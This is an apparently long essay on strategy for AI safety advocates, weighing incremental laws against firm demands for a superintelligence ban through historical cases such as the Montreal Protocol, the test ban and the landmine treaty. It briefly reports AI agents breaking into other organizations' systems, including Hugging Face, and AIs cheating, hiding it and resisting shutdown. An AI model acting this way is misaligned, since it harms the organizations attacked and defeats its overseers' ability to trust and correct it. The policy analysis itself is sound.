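Researchers who study climate policy usually recommend starting with modest measures. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, explains that the first steps are in some ways the hardest, because climate policy threatens powerful industries before it has strong supporters. Early policies should therefore create new interest groups and win over existing ones. For example, a government might subsidize solar panels even if a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply. The companies that make and install the panels then lobby for stricter rules on coal.

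*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) builds a theory of policy sequencing around cases from Germany and California. German support for renewable energy created an industry that wanted more support. California's air pollution agency used expertise from earlier regulation to run a market in emission permits. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, applies the idea to German coal. It recommends linking near-term closures of a few coal plants to higher carbon prices in the following decade, so that the closures have a lasting effect on total emissions.

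*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found that other climate policies consistently came before carbon pricing. This doesn't prove that the earlier policies led to carbon pricing. A country whose voters are growing more worried would probably adopt mild measures first and strict ones later, even if the mild ones did nothing to bring about the strict ones.

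An experiment with Swiss voters comes closer to testing the cause. In *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample to compare packages of climate policies shortly before a national vote. They conclude that policies that bring people benefits first can increase support for higher carbon prices later. This conflicts less with the nudge experiments than it seems to, because Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein measured how people respond when they hear about an easy policy and a costly one together. The sequencing researchers are interested in how people respond after they have lived with the easy policy and benefited from it.

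Sequencing works less well for AI than for climate policy in one respect. Early climate policies create businesses that gain from later ones, since a solar company profits when a coal plant closes. An AI audit law would create auditing firms that gain from more frequent audits but would lose customers if Congress banned the work they audit. The law might therefore build a lobby for better audits and against a ban. Agencies are a more promising source of support, because officials who find something alarming have less to lose than auditing firms by reporting it.

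### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known partial agreement that led to a full one concerned chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

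In the negotiations that followed, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by as much as 95 percent over time, while the European Community preferred to cap production. They settled in between. Under the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrialized countries would hold their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Developing countries got an extra ten years. These cuts would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs survive in the atmosphere for decades and chlorine would have continued to build up even if every country had complied.

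The negotiators had planned in case the cuts were too weak. Article 6 of the treaty required members to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels that had to start work a year earlier. Article 2 let members speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote if the countries in favor accounted for at least half of total consumption. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and no country's legislature had to ratify it. Adding a new chemical to the treaty still required an ordinary amendment.

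There was soon new evidence to consider under this procedure. Two weeks after the signing, scientists who had flown instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing it. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Earlier that month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had told senators that it saw no reason to stop making them. Within days of the report, it announced that it would stop.

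In London in 1990, the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, which persuaded China and India to join. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the industrialized countries' deadline up to 1996. Every country in the world eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around the 2060s.

People who favor compromise can fairly claim this as a success. If the United States had refused anything short of a 95 percent cut in 1987, it might have got a stronger treaty, or none until the new evidence had persuaded everyone. Because a treaty was already in place, governments could respond to that evidence in less than three years. But the review procedure was only part of the reason. DuPont and its competitors could profit from substitutes, and they wanted the same rules for all of them. The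 treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could gain little by refusing to join. An AI company that wants to be first to superintelligence has no obvious substitute to sell, though a ban would still let it sell the less capable systems it already has.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. By early 1963, the talks had stalled over how to tell a secret underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. Meanwhile, fallout from open-air tests was spreading around the world, and parents had learned that it was leaving strontium-90 in their children's teeth.

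The three governments therefore banned the tests they could detect without inspections. The treaty they signed in Moscow on August 5, 1963 prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground testing to continue. The Arms Control Association has tallied their tests before and after the treaty.

| Tests by the US, the Soviet Union and Britain | 1945 to 1963 | After 1963 |
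|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere, in space or under water | 455 | 0 |
| Underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| Total | 591 | 1,199 |

The three original parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did everything it required, but they moved their testing underground and continued to develop new weapons. They averaged about 31 tests a year up to 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, though the later average was far below the 177 tests they carried out in 1962, the busiest year. France and China refused to sign and carried out roughly 70 more atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980.

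People have argued ever since about whether the treaty weakened the pressure for a complete ban. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer writes that American concern about nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, partly because the treaty gave false reassurance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock back from seven to twelve minutes before midnight. Fallout had frightened people who might never have thought about military strategy, and when it stopped, many of them turned to other things. Boyer also gives other reasons, including the Vietnam War, which gave activists a more urgent cause.

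The treaty also strengthened the people who wanted to continue testing. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, President Kennedy promised an energetic program of underground tests and continued funding for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. For the next three decades, those laboratories were among the main opponents of a complete ban.

Defenders of the treaty answer that no complete ban was available in 1963. The two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and if Kennedy had to promise more underground tests to get a partial ban through the Senate, he would have struggled to win a two-thirds vote for a full ban. Without the treaty, atmospheric tests would probably have continued, and their fallout would have caused more cancers. The treaty also showed that the rivals could reach an agreement and keep it, five years before they signed the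 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Both accounts are plausible because they concern different periods. The partial ban did not replace a full one in 1963, but it probably made a full one harder to get afterward by removing the harm that ordinary people had noticed. Governments did not sign a full ban until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force, although the major powers stopped nuclear test explosions in the 1990s.

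The treaty's text gave later campaigners little to use. In the preamble, the parties promised further talks toward ending all tests "for all time", but the treaty set no date for the talks and arranged no review. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties. When other members called a conference in 1991 to turn the treaty into a complete ban, the United States opposed the change and could block it alone.

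An AI law could fail in a similar way. If audits ended incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, the public might lose interest while companies kept working toward superintelligence behind better security. A safety advocate would be wrong to oppose such a law for that reason alone, since fewer break-ins are good in themselves, but she should expect fewer allies afterward.

### Promises that companies can take back

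Agreements with AI companies have mostly been voluntary, so the companies can strengthen or weaken them. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

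Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. Scott Alexander made much the same argument about pressure on the friendliest companies. The argument is reasonable, but it was as true in 2023 as in 2026. A promise to stop only when rivals fall behind depends on the company's position in the race, and outsiders who relied on the original promise relied on something that competition was always likely to undo.

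MIRI's leaders saw this as typical. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them, and that observers praise the company only because they compare it with its competitors. According to the page, they would be appalled by a business in an ordinary industry whose chief executive put the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. This is a complaint about approval, since a safety policy can improve a company's reputation whether or not it limits what the company does.

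Anthropic's policy did lead other leading developers to adopt similar ones, and California then made publishing such a plan a legal duty. But the law lets companies rewrite their plans as long as they publish and explain the changes. Anthropic's promise to pause remained voluntary, and the company later withdrew it.

By September 2026, the companies were making new promises. After a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, Amodei wrote that developers should slow down until safeguards caught up. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought the most effective way to do this would be to regulate every leading American developer, requiring transparency, outside audits and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for a law. Sam Altman said he agreed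 and promised OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator, especially one who can watch a model during training, could learn far more than an auditor who visits twice a year. Two competitors have made the same promise, so neither gives up an advantage to the other, which partly answers the objection that had defeated the promise to pause. But no law stops either company from ending the arrangement.

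### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of control that it recommends:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
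- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from both sets of reviewers

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The document says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, and Trump called it "morally binding".

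In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States compares the accord with the agreements his team negotiated. The committee can impose conditions on foreign investments to protect national security, and by law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Government lawyers would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies agree to meet. He thinks the document contains promising ideas but leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

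Other critics objected to what the accord left out. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies do not have to publish the results of their audits. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, quoted by Nautilus, said the accord lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for failure. Gary Marcus observed that it did not mention slowing down, which some of the same executives had called for earlier in the month.

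AI Central, a newsletter, argues that the accord is worse than useless. It says the leading companies already had all four layers in place, so they promised nothing new. If Congress later wrote those layers into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller competitors and developers of freely available models would have to pay to add them. The accord would then have helped to entrench the largest companies. The newsletter is hostile to these companies and treats their safety campaign as a strategy, but the risk does not depend on anyone's motives. The FRONTIER Act would largely avoid this risk because it would cover only the largest developers.

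There is little sign so far that the accord satisfied regulators. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The European Central Bank had already given the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to explain how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Companies also sometimes act without having promised to. In the same week as the accord, OpenAI announced that, because of safety concerns, it would not release its newest model. The accord may still matter if opponents of a binding law use it to argue that the industry is already regulating itself.

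### The rule that keeps tobacco companies out

Public health officials heard that argument so often from tobacco companies that they wrote a rule against it. In 1954, American cigarette makers promised in a statement published in hundreds of newspapers to put their customers' health first and cooperate with health authorities. They then spent decades disputing evidence that their own scientists had accepted. The rule is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which governments adopted in 2003. It requires the treaty's members to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests.

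Under the 2008 guidelines for applying this rule, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and should do so openly. Governments should reject partnerships with the industry and should not accept a voluntary code from it in place of an enforceable law. The stated reason is that the conflict between the industry's interests and public health is fundamental and irreconcilable. More than 180 countries and the European Union belong to the treaty, although they apply the rule unevenly. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

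Under a similar rule for AI, the White House could not have signed the accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic could not have helped shape state laws. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how far the companies' interests conflict with safety. A cigarette harms people when used as intended, so a tobacco company can't satisfy the health authorities and stay in the same business, but most AI products are not like that. Regulators also need information that only AI companies have, such as how an unreleased model behaves in testing.

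The Montreal Protocol is a reason not to exclude industry completely. Engineers from companies that made and used CFCs served on its technical panels, and the panels' reports showed that governments could phase out the chemicals faster than expected. The engineers had a reason to help because their employers could profit from the alternatives. AI companies might be just as useful in writing standards for audits. But a company trying to build superintelligence has a conflict of interest over whether anyone should build it, and that conflict is much closer to the tobacco industry's. A government could therefore take the companies' technical advice on audits while refusing, as the tobacco guidelines recommend, to accept a voluntary code in place of a law.

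### Why some steps led further

The Montreal Protocol and the Partial Test Ban Treaty both began as compromises that many of their supporters considered inadequate, and both named the full measure as their eventual goal. Presenting a small step as part of a larger goal, as Raimi advises, was therefore not enough to keep the test ban from stalling. The accord resembles the test ban in most of the other ways the two treaties differed.

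| | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban Treaty | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Every four years or sooner, starting in 1990 | None | Regular meetings of the companies |
| How its members can tighten it | A two-thirds vote binds everyone | Each of three governments can block a change | Each company decides for itself |
| Was the harm still visible afterward? | Yes, the ozone hole kept growing | Much less, as fallout declined | Yes, reports of incidents continued |
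| Could the regulated side profit from the next step? | Yes, by selling substitutes | No, the laboratories depended on testing | Mostly no |

Two treaties and one recent pledge are too few to show which of these features matters most. Governments willing to go further may also be more willing to accept a review, so reviews may be only a partial cause of the progress that follows them. The cigarette law of 1965 does suggest that dates help even without goodwill. Tobacco companies did not want Congress to return to the subject, but it had to when the law's bar on advertising rules expired.

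Advocates can write some of these features into an AI law, though no drafting can give a company a reason to welcome a ban on the product it most wants to build. An audit law could let an agency raise its standards without a new vote in Congress, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol could speed up their cuts. It could also require the agency to publish what auditors find, which would help keep the danger visible after the worst incidents stopped. Any limit on state laws could expire on a fixed date, so that companies would need a new law to keep it and would have to offer something in return.

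An AI law may also have less time to work than the Montreal Protocol did. Countries signed the protocol in 1987, reviewed it in 1990 and ended most CFC production in industrialized countries by 1996. An AI law on the same schedule would pass in 2027, come up for review in 2030 and take full effect in 2036. An advocate who expects superintelligence by 2030 would need a review within months, or one that begins automatically when an auditor reports that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

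## Does a firm line move the middle or isolate those who take it?

Advocates who reject a weak bill usually hope their refusal will lead to a stronger one. That could happen if legislators need their support, or if a demand for a ban makes audits look moderate. But legislators may instead stop listening to them and pass nothing.

### Giving up the ability to retreat

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a bargainer can gain by making it impossible to back down. Suppose Abraham would pay up to 450 shekels for Ephron's burial plot, which Ephron values at 200. Abraham signs a contract that requires him to give a neighbor 300 shekels if he pays Ephron more than 210. Any price above 210 would now leave Abraham worse off than no sale, so Ephron does best to accept 210, far below the midpoint of 325. Schelling's own example was a house buyer who makes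 a similar bet with a third party.

The contract helps Abraham only if Ephron knows about it, believes Abraham can't cancel it, and hasn't signed one of his own. If Ephron has promised to pay someone 300 shekels if he sells for less than 400, no price suits them both, and they lose a sale that would have left them 250 shekels better off in total.

Whether to commit therefore depends on what the other side is likely to do. Suppose two sides have ten points to divide. If neither commits, they get five each. If only one commits, it gets eight and the other gets two. If both commit, the talks fail and they get nothing. If the opponent commits with probability *p*, committing yields 8(1 − *p*) points on average and staying flexible yields 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Committing is better when *p* is below 60 percent.

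American tax politics has produced both results. Since the 1980s the activist Grover Norquist has asked candidates to sign a pledge to oppose income tax increases. Most Republicans in Congress have signed it, and Congress has rarely raised income tax rates since the early 1990s. But in 2011 a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans was supposed to agree on how to reduce the deficit. The Republicans resisted higher taxes, and the Democrats resisted cutting benefits unless taxes also rose. The committee reached no agreement, and automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked began in 2013.

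Norquist's pledge has force because the people who sign it can vote on legislation. A campaign group can't block a bill, so its refusal matters only if enough legislators share it. The threat must also concern something the other side wants. AI companies can carry on without a federal audit law, so a vow to reject audits until Congress bans superintelligence gives them no reason to concede. A vow to oppose preemption unless it comes with strong audits does, because they want preemption and need votes from both parties to get it.

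### Supporters who are hard to please

A negotiator can benefit from someone else's firmness. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiators as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must approve the result. He used the term "win-set" for the agreements those people would approve. A small win-set makes it more likely that the talks fail, but it also lets a negotiator say truthfully that she would like to accept an offer and could never get it approved.

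Suppose a Democrat negotiating an AI bill could accept a five-year limit on new state laws, but the safety advocates her party listens to would accept two years at most. If her Republican counterpart wants any limit, he has to settle for two years. If the advocates rejected any limit and he insisted on one, there would be no bill. Putnam mentions the talks over the Falkland Islands before Britain and Argentina went to war in 1982, in which one side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons.

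Firm advocates therefore help a negotiator most when there is something they would accept and she can tell the other side what it is. A group that will denounce every bill short of a ban gives her nothing to bargain with, because she loses its support whichever of those bills she obtains. Leicht advised groups to voice mild reservations in public while privately promising not to fight a deal, but if the other side learned of those promises, it would have no reason to offer more.

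### Experiments on radical flanks

Schelling and Putnam assume everyone knows what they want. The radical flank effect, by contrast, works by changing how people see a movement's moderates. A radical group might make the moderates look reasonable or make the whole movement look extreme.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was always described the same way. The researchers varied the first group's demands and its tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. In one version of its tactics, it marched peacefully. In the other, it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on delivery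 trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year.

The figures below are average support for the moderate group, on a different scale in each experiment.

| The first group's demands and tactics | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
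| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54 times in 100. Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates.

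In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it made the radical demand, and from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics. The loss from the demand was about eight times as large as the moderates' gain from the radical group's tactics.

Most AI safety advocates who hold firm belong in the table's second row. A few activists have blocked OpenAI's doors or gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, but MIRI and ControlAI write books and brief lawmakers. If people respond to them as participants did in these experiments, a demand for a ban will neither help nor hurt the groups asking for audits. The chance of getting a partial measure after a bid for the full one fails, *s* in the earlier worked example, would stay about the same. The groups demanding the ban might become less popular, although slowing AI polls far better than giving up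 meat probably would.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their method may favor the moderates, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and noticed the contrast. They also warn that a movement's opponents may persuade the public that the two groups are the same. Leading the Future could try this by telling congressional offices that anyone who wants audits secretly wants a ban, which would be true of some safety advocates.

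*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, studies a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for a week. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies.

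A United Nations climate conference took place during the same weeks, and there was no comparison group of people who had missed the protest. The conference alone would not explain why awareness of Just Stop Oil in particular was associated with support for Friends of the Earth. But people who began following climate news more closely that month could have learned about both groups.

Other studies have found more mixed results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, by a team that included Willer and Feinberg, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) reports studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain in which disruptive protests turned people against the activists but not against climate action. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues,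 describes two experiments. Radicals raised support for the moderates in one about a British university's catering, but in the other, about fracking in the United States, they lost support themselves without helping the moderates.

The effect may also be brief. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, increased over a 30-day period, articles became more favorable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Comments on left-leaning news sites also became more favorable to it, while comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. None of these changes persisted over longer periods. In Britain, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's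 civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against plans to cut emissions to net zero, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous.

These studies give firm advocates little reason to fear that they will ruin the moderates' chances, or to claim credit for the moderates' successes. The findings may not carry over to AI, because people reading about eating meat or burning oil know roughly what those activities involve, whereas many voters have no settled picture of superintelligence. In the experiments on AI messages described earlier, competing arguments reduced support for the most extreme petitions, though those arguments concerned jobs and growth.

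### Offers that make people angrier

A firm line can also come from what psychologists call a sacred value, something a person refuses to trade for any material benefit. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, and randomly gave each person one of three versions of a peace deal.

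For example, some settlers considered a deal in which Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank and Gaza. Others considered the same deal plus $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. A third group considered the original deal plus a symbolic concession in which Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which they hold sacred.

The responses depended on whether people held the issue sacred. Forty-six percent of settlers said that Jews could never give up part of the Land of Israel, whatever the benefit. The money increased their anger and their support for violent opposition. It weakened the other settlers' opposition to giving up land, as an economist would expect. Ginges and colleagues found the same pattern among the students.

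Symbolic concessions reduced hostility among people who held the issue sacred. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half when Israel made such a concession. Among settlers, intense support for a violent response fell by about three-quarters. The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would bring peace, so the gestures seem to have mattered as recognition.

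Agreements can still include material benefits. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to value 256 possible deals, and both groups on average preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical gains such as freedom of movement. People who would refuse money for their land may welcome a deal that improves their lives without putting a price on the land.

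It is unclear how many people in the AI dispute have sacred values of this kind. Someone who opposes superintelligence because they think it would probably kill everyone is making a prediction, and would accept superintelligence if good evidence showed it was safe. Someone who thinks no company has the right to gamble with other people's lives, whatever the odds, is closer to the settlers who would never give up land. An accelerationist might feel the same way about government control of computing.

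If some advocates think this way, a company that offers them research funding to drop a demand may only confirm their suspicions. It could do better by saying plainly, under its leaders' names, that its product might kill everyone and that the public is entitled to refuse the risk. Safety advocates could acknowledge that people waiting for a cure may die because of delay. Either statement could ease tensions before talks about audits or preemption.

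But few members of Congress have homes that depend on the outcome, and expressing anger in a survey is quite different from voting on a bill. Symbolic concessions are also easy to make, so a company might offer one in place of a binding rule. An advocate should welcome the concession and then judge the bill by what it requires.

### The landmine ban

Campaigners against antipersonnel mines refused to weaken their treaty even for the United States. In the mid-1990s these mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, most of them civilians. Governments agreed in 1996 to tighten an existing treaty that limited how armies could use mines, but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in little more than a year to sign a complete ban. Support for a binding ban soon grew from about 50 governments to more than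 100, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017).

The campaigners knew they might lose the United States. At a meeting before the final talks, Jody Williams, who coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), called for a treaty "without exceptions, reservations or loopholes", as Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reports. The United States joined the talks in Oslo in September 1997 with a list of conditions. The Institute for Policy Studies lists five:

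- an exception for the Korean Peninsula
- a waiver for American systems that mix antitank and antipersonnel mines
- an optional nine-year delay
- a clause that would let countries opt out
- permission to sign with reservations

The other governments turned them down. Axworthy said they "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, saying he had to make American soldiers as secure as possible (Garamone, 1997, *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*). The next day, 89 countries adopted the text.

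Their reasons were practical as well as principled. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that delegates expected Russia and China to stay out regardless, so weakening the treaty for the Americans would not have brought in the other two. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* explains that an exception for advanced American mines would also have been hard to defend to poor countries that could afford only simple ones.

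The voting rules made it possible to refuse the United States. Earlier disarmament talks had usually required consensus, which would have let the United States block the treaty, but the Oslo talks could decide by a two-thirds majority. African countries, some of them full of mines, made up about a third of the participants, so the Americans could not win a vote without them.

The treaty took effect in 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas stayed out. Greece, Turkey, Iraq and Sri Lanka joined later, although the Arms Control Association had expected them to refuse. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, recorded roughly 9,000 casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013.

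Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behavior. ICBL (2016) noted that Russia had reported destroying 10 million mines of various kinds, and that China said it held five million antipersonnel mines, compared with an earlier estimate of 110 million. The campaign had reason to present these figures as a success, and the earlier estimate for China may have been wrong. The United States promised in 2014 not to use antipersonnel mines outside Korea, dropped that promise in 2020 and restored it in 2022.

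The trend then reversed. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. Landmine Monitor counted more than 5,700 casualties worldwide in 2023. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

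A country can withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it must wait until the fighting ends. A government that fears invasion therefore has to leave before it happens. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, though the text has no provision for that. In 1997 the United States had proposed a right to withdraw if attacked. Such a clause might have kept the five European countries in the treaty longer, but it would also have released members just when they were most likely to lay mines.

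Refusing the exceptions was probably still the right decision. The campaigners got a ban that changed what most of the world's armies did for about 25 years, and the concessions on offer would have added one important country at most. The ban was useful without that country because a landmine ban does good in proportion to how many countries obey it. People can safely walk across a cleared field in Mozambique even if China keeps its mines in storage.

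The landmine campaigners could do without the holdouts, but a ban on superintelligence would need the countries most able to build it. If 120 countries signed one and the United States and China did not, those two could carry on, and the signatories would be in as much danger as everyone else. Safety advocates can still ask, as the delegates in Oslo did, whether a particular concession would actually bring in the country it was meant for. They can also look for places where no single opponent has a veto, as advocates in New York and California did when Congress was deadlocked.

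### Why slowing down became respectable

Leaders of AI companies used to treat slowing down as a fringe demand. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and no leading company did. Leahy and Gabe complained that year that Amodei made a moratorium sound extreme. In 2026 the letter "Pacing the Frontier" made the case for going more slowly, as did Amodei in a September essay, and Altman agreed with him. By then the head of an AI company could call for a slower pace, though that is far less than a ban.

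Firm advocates can argue that they helped make officials receptive, but the models may have frightened officials without anyone's help. Shlegeris and Soares debated this in 2025, in the exchange that followed Soares's case for courage. Shlegeris thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that he had found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023. He also thought that reports of an AI cheating and hiding it, or resisting shutdown, influenced officials at least as much as AI's growing abilities did, and somebody had to bring those reports to their offices.

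The summer's incidents are the obvious reason for the timing of Amodei's essay. He wrote it about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and his call for embedded evaluators closely fits that kind of incident. A company leader may also have commercial reasons to support pacing, since a slowdown that applies to every company protects the one in the lead.

But the incidents can't explain everything, because opinion in Congress was already moving. The head of a French think tank that lobbies officials on these risks counted 40 current members who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by about July 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. He admits that his work gives him a stake in the answer. Models also improved over those years, so his count doesn't separate the effect of advocacy from that of progress in AI.

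His account of his own meetings is more revealing. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about hacking, the officials he met worried about cyberattacks but mostly didn't think beyond them, and some asked whether the alarm was just hype. He concludes that an event changes policy only if people already know what it would mean. If he is right, advocacy and incidents make each other more effective, so it is hard to credit a policy change to one or the other.

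Researchers could learn more if a group like ControlAI chose at random which lawmakers to brief first. They could then compare those lawmakers' statements and votes with those of colleagues still waiting for a briefing. Both sets of lawmakers would have read the same news about Hugging Face, so a lasting difference would be due to the briefings. Comparing countries with similar news coverage but different amounts of lobbying would give weaker evidence, because advocates probably go where politicians already listen.

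The remedies people ask for are another clue. Someone who had only read about break-ins would want better security and perhaps audits. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid superintelligence, which no incident had involved. Its sponsors must have got that idea from someone, and safety advocates had been promoting it for years. If interest in slowing down faded over a long period without incidents, as interest in nuclear weapons did after 1963, fear of visible harm was probably its main cause.

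The incidents probably did most to make company leaders feel urgency, while advocates did more to supply the idea of a halt. Even so, this would mainly support speaking bluntly and asking for a lot. To credit refusal, we would need a case in which advocates turned down an offer and got a better one as a result.

### What alarm does to judgment

A movement that succeeds by raising alarm may become worse at noticing when it is wrong. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, a researcher at OpenAI argued that the safety community had benefited from treating its problem as a solvable technical one. He worried that as activism took over, members would see the problem as hopeless and oppose useful research because it might reassure people. He compared this with environmentalists who oppose nuclear power or carbon capture for not solving the "real problem". He disclosed his employer and said he too wanted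 AI to develop more slowly.

One reader answered that the story works just as well in reverse. Quiet technical work might achieve too little in time, or draw more talent into the race, while public campaigning might win the kind of laws and money that environmentalists won for clean energy. The researcher replied that money speeds up safety research less easily than solar power, because progress is harder to measure, so a movement that gave up clear thinking for political success would be making a worse trade than the climate movement had. Another reader saw no need for a trade, since people can accept what activists get right without accepting their mistakes.

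That is possible for an individual but difficult for an organization that depends on its supporters. A campaign that has spent years telling donors that only a ban will save them would find it awkward to report that a new safety method works. The commitment Schelling recommends makes this worse, because a bargainer who has made retreat impossible can't easily respond to new evidence. AI companies, with far more money at stake, face a similar temptation to resist evidence of danger.

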